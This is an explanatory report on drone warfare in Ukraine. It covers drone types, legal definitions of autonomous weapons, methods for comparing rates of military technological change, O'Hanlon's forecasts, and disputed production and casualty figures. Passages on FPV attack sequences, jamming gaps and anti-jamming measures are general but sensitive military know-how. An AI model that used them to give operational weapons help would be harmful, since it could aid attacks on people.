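# Drone Warfare and the Pace of Military Autonomy: Are Battlefield Drones Advancing Faster than Other Military Technologies?

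## What are battlefield drones, and what makes a weapon autonomous?

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle steered by a person at a distance or by onboard software. Most are aircraft, and "drone" alone usually means an aircraft; the others are called "ground drones" and "sea drones". Armies have used drones for decades, mainly for surveillance. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies began to fight with small, cheap drones that they expect to lose. Ukraine now fields around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Software has meanwhile taken over part of the flying and aiming. Governments, lawyers and engineers give different answers about when a remote-controlled weapon becomes autonomous, partly because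 they disagree and partly because they use the word "autonomous" for quite different machines.

### The main kinds of drone

The figures below are rough. Prices in particular swing with the camera, the battery and the explosive.

| Kind | Main job | Size | Range | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera quadcopter | Watching, directing fire, dropping grenades | Fits in a small bag | 3–15 km | A few thousand dollars |
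| FPV drone | Flying into vehicles and soldiers | Propellers 7–10 inches across | 10–20 km | Several hundred dollars |
| One-way attack drone | Hitting depots, power stations and other fixed targets | About 3.5 m long (Shahed) | 1,000 km or more | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Large reusable aircraft | Long surveillance flights, firing missiles | Wingspan 12–20 m | Hundreds of km or more | $5 million to $30 million |
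| Ground drone | Carrying supplies and wounded, laying or clearing mines | Suitcase to small car | A few km to tens of km | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars |
| Sea drone | Ramming ships with explosives | Small speedboat | Hundreds of km | A few hundred thousand dollars |

The camera quadcopter is usually a consumer product, often the Mavic from the Chinese company DJI. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's interview study for the Australian Army Research Centre, quotes a Ukrainian pilot who can fly a shop-bought Mavic 3 kilometres. With better antennas and signal boosters, the same aircraft can fly 15 kilometres out and 15 back, with some luck and no jamming.

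FPV stands for "first-person view". The pilot wears goggles that show the live picture from the drone's nose. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), Ukrainian forces sort these drones mostly by propeller diameter and have come to prefer 9- and 10-inch models, which carry more and fly further than the 7-inch ones common in 2022. Crews can fit an FPV drone with an explosive to use it as a small guided missile, a release mechanism to drop bombs, or a radio repeater to relay signals for other drones. The term "FPV" describes how a drone is flown, so it also covers Russia's Molniya, which is shaped like a model aeroplane but flown by camera in the same way. The Molniya sometimes carries a smaller FPV quadcopter towards the front line and releases it.

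One-way attack drones, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, mostly fly without a remote pilot. The launch crew enters the target's coordinates, and the drone flies there and explodes. Large reusable drones, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, fire their weapons and return to base.

Ground drones are used for reconnaissance, ammunition delivery, engineering tasks and evacuation of the wounded, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). They can also fight. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian troops attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground and FPV drones and no infantry, though CSIS points out that people steered all of them by remote control. At sea, Ukrainian drones have struck the missile ship Ivanovets, the landing ship Caesar Kunikov and the Kerch bridge to Crimea. Russia then moved most of its Black Sea Fleet away from the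 Ukrainian coast, according to the Center for Civil Liberties' *The Legality of the Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems Under International Law*.

### One FPV attack, from search to impact

Suppose an armoured vehicle is standing under trees eight kilometres from a Ukrainian drone team. Usually the crew of a camera quadcopter finds it first and sends video to a command post. Ukrainian units share such video through Delta, a battlefield map and messaging system that volunteers started in 2016. A commander looks at the video and decides whether to attack. If so, an engineer attaches the charge to an FPV drone, the pilot puts on goggles and takes off, and a colleague watches for signs of jamming. According to CSIS, it takes three to six people to hit one target with one FPV drone.

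The attack now depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying the camera picture back. The pilot navigates by roads and tree lines, often with directions from the quadcopter crew, who can still see the target. Satellite navigation plays little part in this flight, and many FPV drones have no receiver for it. It matters more to the quadcopter, which needs it to hold its position and report where the vehicle is, and most to a one-way attack drone, which has to fly hundreds of kilometres with no pilot watching the route. A defender who jams satellite navigation can therefore send a Shahed off course without affecting an FPV drone.

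Defenders try to stop an FPV drone with a jammer, a transmitter that fills the drone's radio frequency with noise. As the drone approaches a jammer on the target vehicle, the control signal gets weaker and the noise gets stronger, until the drone can no longer detect the pilot's commands. The video link is harder for that jammer to block because its receiver is back with the pilot. But even without jamming, the ground can block the video when the drone dives below the level of the trees and hills, in the seconds when the pilot needs it most. Defenders can also intercept older analogue video. One of Molloy's interviewees describes tuning a receiver to the drone's frequency and watching where it was going.

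A jammer only works on the frequencies it covers. By 2025 FPV links could use frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Molloy found that jamming along the front left gaps in that range. Pilots can also counter jamming more thoroughly in two ways. A fibre-optic drone unreels a hair-thin glass cable as it flies, which carries the commands and picture, so there is no radio link to jam. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the vehicle on the screen while the picture is still good, and onboard software steers the drone the rest of the way. If the drone hits, its charge explodes, and the crew of the quadcopter still overhead check the damage.

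### Autonomy, one function at a time

That last drone was autonomous in one respect, because it flew itself for a few seconds. But people found the vehicle, decided to attack it and flew the drone for most of the route. Looking at a weapon's functions separately is therefore more useful than classifying the whole weapon as autonomous or not, and five functions cover most of an attack.

Navigating means reaching a place without a pilot steering. A Shahed does this with satellite signals and motion sensors, and some drones can match the ground below against stored images when the satellite signal fails. Recognising means labelling what the camera sees, such as "tank" or "truck". Developers call this automatic target recognition, and in Ukraine they tend to train small models on small sets of pictures because the software has to run on a cheap chip in a drone that will soon be destroyed. Tracking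 means following one object from frame to frame while it moves and the drone closes in. Tracking software can follow a patch of pixels without identifying the object as a tank. Choosing means deciding which object in view to attack. Attacking means diving at the target, releasing the bomb or detonating.

These functions can be separated because they are different computing problems, and in Ukraine they are often sold as separate products. In interviews with manufacturers, CSIS found that companies sell modules that fit an FPV drone, a long-range drone or a gun turret on a ground drone. Each module is a compact chip with its software and sometimes a camera. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) lists recognition modules separately from modules for navigation and terminal guidance, and adds that a person still approves most attacks.

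A drone can therefore be fully autonomous in one function and incapable of another. A Shahed flying to fixed coordinates may navigate a thousand kilometres unaided but recognise nothing when it arrives, so it will hit a crowd that has gathered there. An FPV drone with terminal guidance tracks a target that a person has chosen. A turret on a ground drone might recognise and follow a soldier while one person drives the vehicle and another decides whether to fire.

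Choosing a target can be trivial to program once recognition works. The software can simply be told to attack the first object it labels "tank" with enough confidence. Choosing well is harder, because the software would have to cope with decoys, wrecks and soldiers trying to surrender. But even the crude version takes the decision about a particular target away from a person, which is why most legal and policy definitions centre on target selection.

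### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a U.S. Department of Defense directive generally known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". Most other definitions resemble this one or dispute it. The first version, from 2012, said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word "human" had been removed, but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

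The directive has a second category, the semi-autonomous weapon system, which is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may search for, identify and rank candidate targets, time the shot and home in, as long as a person chooses the target. Because the classification depends on who selected the target, an FPV drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous even if the pilot has lost contact and can no longer call it off, whereas a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself is autonomous even if an officer beside it can switch it off at any moment.

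An operator may also select a group of targets, which makes the distinction harder to draw. Under the directive, "a particular formation of enemy tanks" qualifies as a group, but a model of tank does not. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the law and policy journal Just Security, describes a swarm of drones sent against a formation that a scout saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, little difference remains between "those tanks" and "any tank around here."

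Public debate mostly uses different terms. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack; with a human *on* the loop, a person supervises and can stop it. Just Security matches the first roughly to the semi-autonomous category and the second to what the Pentagon calls "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. The directive does not require either arrangement for all weapons. It never uses the phrase "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the 2012 version. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify what is appropriate. Diplomats have had similar trouble defining the human role. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the expert group on autonomous weapons under the CCW, the UN Convention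 on Certain Conventional Weapons, replaced the popular phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The same machine can also fall into either category, depending on its settings and orders. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet in 2023 Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which puts the person back in the loop, and an outsider could not tell from watching the drone fly which arrangement was in use.

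Some definitions used outside the United States are broader than the American one, and others are narrower. Under the broader ones, favoured by the International Committee of the Red Cross and many campaigners, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without human intervention, however simple its mechanism. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the "standard view". It includes weapons several decades old, and even landmines, which the American directive excludes. The CCW expert group's 2026 wording is close to the American one but covers only *lethal* systems, those able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood doubt that this narrows the definition much, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

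Some definitions are much stricter. In 2017 the British defence ministry called a system autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Almost nothing that flies would have met that standard, so the assurance committed Britain to little. The ministry has since softened the wording. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must be an artificial agent able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that rewrites itself in the field could never pass a legal review, so the definition settles the argument about a ban in advance. Their objection seems a little hard on Taddeo and Blanchard, who say only that such a weapon *may* also change its own rules,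 but the general worry is fair.

Applied to actual weapons, the definitions come out like this:

| Weapon | US directive | Red Cross and similar | Britain, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone under a pilot's control to the end | No | No | No |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance to a vehicle the pilot picked | No (semi-autonomous) | No | No |
| Shahed flying to fixed coordinates | No | No | No |
| Missile-defence gun on automatic, with a supervisor | Yes (operator-supervised) | Yes | No |
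| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Landmine | Outside its scope | Yes, read literally | No |

The American directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, though no new version seems to have appeared by early December. CSIS wants the revised definition to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once, as well as the drone itself, because that software may be what selects the targets.

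Ukraine, where most of this is being tested, had no definition of "autonomous" in law or official policy in March 2025. CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, so a drone that a manufacturer advertises as autonomous may only be unmanned. Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation, has since published *Guidelines & Key Issues* (2026), a booklet for Ukraine's forces. It defines an autonomous unmanned system much as the Americans do, as one that can detect, identify, select and engage targets by itself once activated. But the booklet only makes recommendations and notes a lack of clear regulations, and no Ukrainian statute appears to define the term yet. Officially, Ukraine fields no weapons that select and engage targets without a person, although Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports an unconfirmed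 claim that its forces tested some in combat around mid-2024.

### Armed drones before 2022

For a long time armed drones were large, expensive and rare. The United States began firing missiles from Predator aircraft in Afghanistan in 2001, and for years it flew them mostly over places where nobody could shoot them down or jam them. Only three countries had armed drones in 2010, by Molloy's count; by 2024 more than 40 did. Armed drones also became smaller and cheaper. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, and in 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2s and Israeli one-way attack drones to destroy Armenian armour and air defences in Nagorno-Karabakh. Weapons that choose their own targets predate all of these drones. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, which, as Just Security observes,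 arguably makes it autonomous under the American definition. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts took this to be the first autonomous attack on people, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this, saying that a person carries out the Kargu-2's strikes.

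## How can the speed of different weapons technologies be compared?

People who say that drones are "advancing faster" than other weapons may mean that drones perform better or cost less each year, that they reach troops sooner, that engineers revise them more often, that armies adopt them more quickly, or that they change more battles. Each of these is measured in a different unit, and a weapon can do very well on one measure and badly on another.

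### Five measures of speed

Annual improvement measures how much a weapon changes from one year to the next, such as how much further it flies or how much less it costs. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, a RAND paper (Osburg, Lathrop et al., 2026), puts the price of today's uncrewed systems orders of magnitude below that of purpose-built military platforms. This compares two kinds of machine at one moment, so it does not show how quickly drone prices are falling. A $500 drone that also cost $500 five years ago has not improved in price.

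Time to field is the time from the start of a weapon's development to its first use by troops. The atomic bomb took about three years from the founding of the Manhattan Project in 1942. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, points out in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2018) that many modern defence systems take a couple of decades. A long development time therefore does not show that a weapon is unusually ambitious.

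Drones stand out most for how often they are revised. Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin, who leads Britain's Integrated Warfare Centre, gives a rough timetable in *Wars Are Hard to Win* (2026): new code every few days, a larger software upgrade after about six weeks and probably a hardware change after six months. The same article adds that whole generations of technology can come and go while the front line moves only a few metres. A weapon that is among the fastest to be revised can therefore still rank near the bottom for ground gained.

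Speed of adoption is how quickly armies buy and use a technology. After four years of war, Ukraine was using up 9,000 drones a day, according to the Hoover Institution. But adoption can rise quickly while the technology hardly changes. Islamic State's grenade-dropping quadcopters date from 2016, and much of the change after 2022 came from two large armies doing similar things on a far larger scale.

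Effect in battle is the hardest to measure, because it depends on the enemy, the terrain and everything else the army is doing. The United States dropped only two atomic bombs in the Second World War and had no time for a cycle of revisions. Unlike the FPV drone, the bomb therefore ranks last on adoption and revision, though hardly anyone would rank it last on effect.

### Working out an annual rate

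Only annual improvement has a standard formula, the same as for compound interest:

annual rate = (later value ÷ earlier value)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

As an invented example, suppose a drone flies 10 kilometres in 2022 and its successor flies 20 kilometres in 2026. Dividing the later range by the earlier one gives 2. Because the increase took four years, we take the fourth root of 2, which is about 1.19, and subtract 1 to get growth of about 19% a year. (Dividing the total gain of 100% by four would give 25%, which is too high because each year's gain builds on the year before.) If a missile's range grew from 500 to 600 kilometres over the same four years, the same calculation would give about 4.7% a year.

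The choice of what to measure matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Suppose the invented drone's price also falls from $1,000 in 2022 to $500 in 2026, which the formula gives as −16% a year. Suppose too that jamming cuts its hit rate, the share of launched drones that strike their target, from 40% to 20% over the same period. A hit cost $1,000 ÷ 0.4, or $2,500, in 2022, and costs $500 ÷ 0.2, also $2,500, in 2026. Depending on the measure, an analyst could correctly report that this drone has improved by 19% a year, become 16% cheaper each year, or made no progress.

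Many technologies have no consistent published series of performance figures, and armies keep many of their own figures secret. Christopher Magee's group at MIT has tried to estimate improvement rates from patents instead. The group compared measured improvement rates for about 30 technologies with the patents in each field. Technologies tended to improve faster when their patents were more central in the citation network, meaning roughly that more of the paths from older inventions to newer ones ran through them. In 2021 Singh, Triulzi and Magee applied this relationship to 1,757 technology areas covering nearly all US patents, and estimated that more than 80% of the areas improve by less than 25% a year.

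Estimates based on patent citations can suggest whether a weapon's parts, such as batteries, cameras or radio chips, are improving quickly, and so how much of a drone's progress comes from suppliers rather than its makers' own work. They are a poor guide to the weapon as a whole. A Ukrainian workshop that moves its drones to a new radio frequency is unlikely to file a patent, and a state may keep its best missile work out of the patent system altogether. Citation networks also contain no information about recent changes in enemy jamming.

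### Three traps

Young technologies start from a low base, so even small gains produce high percentage growth. In the invented example, the drone's annual rate is four times the missile's, yet the missile gained 100 kilometres of range and the drone gained 10. Adoption figures have the same problem. Molloy's count of countries with armed drones rose from three in 2010 to more than 40 in 2024, or about 20% a year. At that rate, every country would have them by the early 2030s and growth would have to stop, so a technology's early growth rate is a weak guide to its growth a decade later.

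A revision may also only restore performance lost to an enemy countermeasure. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a drone hits 40% of the time, a new jammer cuts that to 10%, and a new radio brings it back to 40%. The hit rate has quadrupled from its low point but is no higher than it was at the start. The new radio is still worth having, since the drone would be nearly useless without it, but counting revisions would overstate the drone's progress. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study of the war by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the fast cycle of innovation on both sides as one reason drones had not given either side a decisive edge.

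Advances in one technology can also offset advances in another outside drone warfare, sometimes over decades. O'Hanlon describes a new kind of low-frequency sonar that might detect certain objects up to about ten times further away, but submarines have also become much quieter. The US Navy could once usually detect a noisy submarine by listening alone before it came close enough to fire. To get the same warning now, it has to send out sound pulses and wait for the echo. Although both technologies have improved a great deal, the searching ship is arguably no better off.

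The last mistake to avoid is comparing a wartime programme with a peacetime one. An army at war can try out a weapon on the enemy and discard it if it fails, whereas a peacetime army has to guess what the enemy will do and often wants a weapon that will last for 30 years. In ChinaTalk's interview *War in Taiwan*, O'Hanlon recalls that the US Air Force was investigating drones in the 1990s and deploying some, but preferred to leave bombing to pilots. It was the CIA that armed them, because it had specific jobs to do, especially after the attacks of September 2001, and could not afford a fleet of stealth aircraft. The technology stayed much the same, but the need became more urgent and a different organisation took charge.

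If drones in Ukraine change faster than an American fighter jet, the difference might be due to the technology or to the war. A fairer test would compare those drones with other weapons in the same war, or with drones developed by a country at peace.

### O'Hanlon's ratings of 29 technologies

O'Hanlon has made one of the few systematic attempts to compare the pace of change across military technologies. It grew out of an argument in the 1990s, when many American strategists believed that a "revolution in military affairs" had begun, a change in warfare as large as the arrival of tank offensives and aircraft carriers around the Second World War. Some expected new sensors to make the oceans transparent. Others, he told ChinaTalk, expected that by 2010 tanks would weigh a quarter as much as usual and drive over rough ground at 125 miles per hour.

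In a book published in 2000, O'Hanlon split military technology into 29 categories and assessed each one separately. He began with physics, to see what was possible. For example, light and radio waves penetrate at most 100 to 200 metres of seawater, so the oceans would stay opaque. He then read the scientific and engineering literature in each field to see what laboratories were likely to produce within 20 years. Finally, he asked experts, including some at the big American weapons laboratories, what they thought of his estimates.

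Each category got one of three ratings. "Moderate" meant that performance might improve by a few percent, or at most 20 percent or so, over 20 years. "High" meant an improvement of perhaps 50 to 100 percent. "Revolutionary" meant that a technology would be able to do important battlefield tasks it previously could not even attempt. Elsewhere he defines revolutionary change as progress that "renders obsolete old weapons, tactics, and operational approaches" and makes new ones possible, which is a considerably harder test. He concedes that the ratings are subjective and somewhat imprecise.

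Put through the formula, his thresholds are lower than they sound. An improvement of 50 to 100% over 20 years is only 2 to 3.5% a year, and a "moderate" technology improves by about 1% a year or less. Some figures that O'Hanlon cites in his reports and in the interview show how widely real technologies differ:

| What improved | Change | Period | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed of large warships | About 30 to 35 knots | 60 years | 0.3% |
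| Car engine power for a given engine size | Up by about a third | About 18 years | 1.6% |
| Transistors on a computer chip | About 10 million to 1 billion | 15 years | 36% |

For 2000 to 2020, he forecast revolutionary change in only two categories, computer hardware and computer software. He expected high change in eight: robotics, radio communications, laser communications, chemical detectors, biological detectors, biological weapons, nonlethal weapons and radio-frequency weapons. He forecast moderate change in the other 19, including ships, armour, jet engines and rockets.

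In 2018, O'Hanlon graded his own forecast in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* and concluded that his cautious view had generally held up. That seems right on the main question, since no sweeping revolution arrived, but his forecasts for individual technologies held up less well. He changed 10 of the 29 ratings. Both "revolutionary" forecasts survived, as did 17 of the 19 "moderate" ones, while the other two, radar and missiles, moved up to "high". All eight "high" forecasts were wrong. Seven of those technologies slipped to "moderate", and robotics rose to "revolutionary". Rating all 29 technologies "moderate" would have been right 24 times, against O'Hanlon's 19, but would have missed computers, which drove much of the change that did occur.

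O'Hanlon's explanation for underrating robotics is the most useful part of the exercise. Drones improved because computers and other components shrank and could be combined in one small machine, and he admits that he had not appreciated how much this would matter "by looking at individual areas of technology one by one". This is a weakness of the method, since assessing technologies separately tends to miss weapons that combine several of them. He also considers the wars after 2001 important, because they gave American forces life-or-death reasons to develop drones. Knowing the physical limits on drones did not help in predicting that demand.

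### The forecast for 2020 to 2040, and events since

O'Hanlon's second forecast keeps the method and adds ten categories, including artificial intelligence, offensive cyber operations and quantum computing. He expected more change than in the previous 20 years and thought that a true military revolution might happen this time. His main expectations were:

| Technology | Expected change, 2020–2040 |
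|---|---|
| Computers and robotics | Still fast-moving, after revolutionary change in 2000–2020 |
| Artificial intelligence and big data | Breakthroughs |
| Lasers, rail guns, hypersonic missiles, reusable rockets, uncrewed submarines, biological pathogens | May advance very fast |
| Nanomaterials in explosives, body armour and batteries | Up to 50–100% better, where cost allows |
| Transport aircraft | Typically 10–25% better |
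| Most sensors and major vehicles | No dramatic change |
| Nuclear and chemical weapons | No dramatic change in most underlying technologies |

NATO's *Science & Technology Trends*, which covers the same two decades, reached a similar view using a different method. In passages quoted in *Technology disruption*, it expected data, artificial intelligence, autonomy, space and hypersonic technology to disrupt military capabilities within 5 to 10 years, if they were not already doing so. It expected quantum technology, biotechnology and new materials to take 10 to 20 years.

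Six years into the forecast period, robotics is O'Hanlon's clearest success. In 2018 he thought it remarkable that the Pentagon owned some 20,000 uncrewed vehicles of all types. Ukraine now uses 9,000 drones a day and gets through that number in a little over two days, although most of its drones are far smaller and many are built to be used once. O'Hanlon also wrote that a quadcopter costing hundreds of dollars could fly about a kilometre, whereas an FPV drone at a similar price now flies 10 kilometres or more. A tenfold gain over eight years is about 33% a year, close to the pace of computer chips, but this overstates the progress because the two drones are different products and the FPV drone has the large advantage of not needing range for a return flight.

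Drones developed somewhat differently from how O'Hanlon expected, however. He wrote a good deal about swarms, groups of small robots that communicate with one another and concentrate their attack where the defence is weak. CNAS found in early 2024 that the drones in Ukraine mostly still had human pilots and were not broadly networked. Much of the effect he expected from coordination came instead from low cost and large numbers.

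His forecasts for other weapons have done less well so far. He wrote that rail guns, which fire projectiles with electromagnetic force, might soon replace the ordinary guns on some large ships, but the US Navy halted its programme in 2021. He also noted plans to prototype a defensive laser for fighter jets by 2021, but the US Air Force ended that project in 2024 without testing the laser on a fighter. Reusable rockets have fared much better, and SpaceX now routinely lands and reflies its boosters. With 14 years left, it is too early to mark any of these forecasts wrong, and a low score in 2026 may reflect one programme's budget more than the physics.

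Whether drones are "revolutionary" depends on which of O'Hanlon's two definitions one applies. A team of soldiers can now chase a single moving vehicle ten kilometres away with a weapon costing several hundred dollars, arguably a task they could not have attempted before. It is much less clear that drones have made older weapons obsolete. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper argues that the trends in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs. Mandle (2026), writing for the US Army War College, sees them as one more stage of a longer information revolution, which has not made conventional forces obsolete. An article in War on the Rocks accepts that the rapid revision of drones is genuine innovation but denies that this alone makes a revolution. These writers mostly agree that drones change quickly but disagree about their effect in battle, and counting revisions cannot settle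 that disagreement.

O'Hanlon does not seem to have published new ratings since the full-scale war in Ukraine began. In Defense News' *Putting the digital revolution in context* (2021), he was still wary of predicting a change on the scale of the Second World War, partly because nuclear weapons would keep deterring large wars and partly because precision weapons and military robots were already about 30 years old. He has since changed his view, at least for one kind of fighting. According to *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird, 2026), O'Hanlon said in a podcast that August that the war had "revolutionized the close fight", with drones replacing artillery and making it nearly impossible to move unseen. But he attributed this to a front line that has barely moved for years, which lets both armies pack it with drones. He expected something similar in Korea, where the border is heavily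 fortified, and much less change in a war of movement in the Baltic states.

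## How fast have drones changed in recent wars?

The war in Ukraine has produced far more figures about drones than any other war, but most come from people with a stake in what they show. President Volodymyr Zelensky and his ministers quote production figures while asking allies for money, drone units report their own hits, and each side's intelligence services estimate the other's output. Even if these figures are heavily exaggerated, the change since 2022 is very large. Output and use have grown many times over, while range has grown more modestly and a basic FPV drone costs about what it did three years ago.

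### How many drones Ukraine and Russia make

Published figures for Ukraine rise from a few thousand drones in 2022 to millions by 2024. The earlier figures below come from Molloy, Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* (2026), and *Mapping the MilTech War* (2026), a study by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri). Zelensky gave the figure of 10 million and a target of 20 million in July 2026, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). The estimate of 8–9 million comes from Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*.

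| Year | Ukrainian output | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 drones | Molloy |
| 2023 | Tens of thousands | Kostiuk and colleagues |
| 2024 | 2.2 million FPV drones | Zelensky |
| 2025 | 3 million FPV drones | Just Security |
| 2025 | 4.5 million FPV drones | Molloy |
| 2026 | 8–9 million FPV drones | Firsov |
| 2026 | 10 million drones of all kinds | Zelensky |

The higher figure for 2025 matches the number of FPV drones that Ukraine's defence ministry said early that year it planned to buy, so it may be a target rather than a count. The lower figure fits better with the army's use, which the Hoover Institution reported as 9,000 drones a day after four years of war, or about 3.3 million a year.

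Output grew roughly 21-fold a year from 2022 to 2024, mostly because it started close to zero. It slightly less than doubled each year from 2024 to 2026, using the middle of Firsov's range. The second rate is more useful and doesn't require choosing between the two figures for 2025, but it measures adoption rather than performance.

Reports on drone production also confuse capacity, orders, deliveries and output. *Mapping the MilTech War* reports that Ukraine's government can afford only about a third of what its arms industry could make. Manufacturers with idle workshops therefore have a reason to advertise their capacity, and so does a government looking for foreign buyers. In early 2026, Just Security put the capacity for FPV drones at more than 8 million a year, close to the number Firsov later gave for actual output. If both figures are right, that would mean the factories ran at nearly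 full capacity all year, which is possible with more foreign money but would be a big change.

The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, adds to the confusion, because the press release quoted in the article is about deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency, not production. These deliveries were 3.7 times as high as in the same months of 2025, which is a rise of 270%, not 370%. Orders were 5.5 times as high. One agency's purchases can grow faster than the industry, since brigades and charities buy drones too. More growth is coming if funding lasts. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes*, Ukraine intends to expand its long-range attacks even though Washington has asked it to put the front line first.

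Estimates of Russian output come mostly from Russia's opponents. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service said that Russia planned to make about 2 million FPV drones in 2025. In November 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, warned that Russia could use about 20 million drones in 2027, according to Ukrinform's *Наступного року РФ може використати проти України близько 20 мільйонів дронів*. A tenfold rise in two years is not absurd given Ukraine's record, but the first figure is a production plan for FPV drones and the second is a forecast of the use of drones in general. The forecast also comes from an official whose job is to persuade European governments to spend more on defence.

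Russia's long-range drones are easier to count because Ukraine's air force tracks them as they arrive. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that Russian air attacks rose a little over fourfold, from 13,300 in 2024 to about 56,700 in 2025. Long-range drones carried out 96% of them.

### Range, payload and price

Performance has improved much more slowly. Kostiuk and colleagues put the range of a Mavic quadcopter at 8 to 10 kilometres in 2022 and 10 to 15 in 2025. The midpoint of these estimates rose by about 12% a year, and much of the gain came from signal amplifiers that crews added to the same aircraft.

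Nobody seems to have published consistent figures for the range of FPV drones over time. Radio-controlled ones now typically reach 10 to 20 kilometres. Manila Bulletin's *High-tech drones turn Ukraine's front line into a deadly kill zone* (2025) is consistent with this, describing what medics saw in August 2025 as a danger zone up to 20 kilometres deep. The range of fibre-optic models has grown faster, from 5–15 kilometres in 2024 to typically 15–25 in January 2026, and Russia reportedly has some that reach 65.

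Payload has increased mainly because crews have switched to larger aircraft. A 7-inch FPV drone lifts roughly 1 to 2 kilograms and a 10-inch one perhaps 3. Molloy reports that heavy multirotor bombers, often nicknamed Baba Yaga, lift up to 15 kilograms over as much as 40 kilometres, while Ifri puts their payload at 20 to 40 kilograms. The figures may describe different aircraft. They may also be maximums, and a drone usually cannot carry its maximum load over its maximum range.

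The price of an ordinary FPV drone has barely changed since 2023, when Ukrainian volunteers were building them for around $400. Just Security puts it at $300 to $400. Special versions cost more. The 117 FPV drones that Ukraine launched from inside Russia against airbases in June 2025 cost about $1,000 each. Some parts have also become more expensive. A 50-kilometre spool of optical fibre went from about $300 to $2,500, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), so the cable alone can now cost seven times as much as a complete radio-controlled drone.

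Larger savings have come from new designs. The Hornet, made by a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, carries a 5-kilogram warhead up to 200 kilometres and costs about $5,000. Russia's Lancet X-51 has a similar range and warhead but costs around $68,000. However, the two drones come from different manufacturers, so the price gap is little evidence of how quickly either has cut its own prices.

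The average price of the drones Ukraine buys may have fallen. In the first half of 2026 its procurement agency signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, according to The Kyiv Independent (2026). By October it had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as a year earlier. The two figures do not cover quite the same months, but if they did, the average drone would cost a little over a third of what it did in 2025. The agency may simply have bought more of the cheapest types, though.

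### "80% of casualties"

The most widely repeated figure about the war in Ukraine is that drones cause around 80% of casualties. Molloy and The Kyiv Independent both give it, and OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, gives 70–80% for Russian casualties. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the share rose from under 10% in 2022 to 70–80% by 2025. Their footnote leads to a single interview, in November 2025, with a captain who commands a drone platoon. Reuters then carried their figures to newspapers around the world in *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026).

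The captain may well be right, but he has seen only part of a very long front and has every reason to think highly of drones. The newspapers that repeated his estimate added no evidence. Checking it properly would require a record of what caused each death and wound on both sides, and neither army publishes one.

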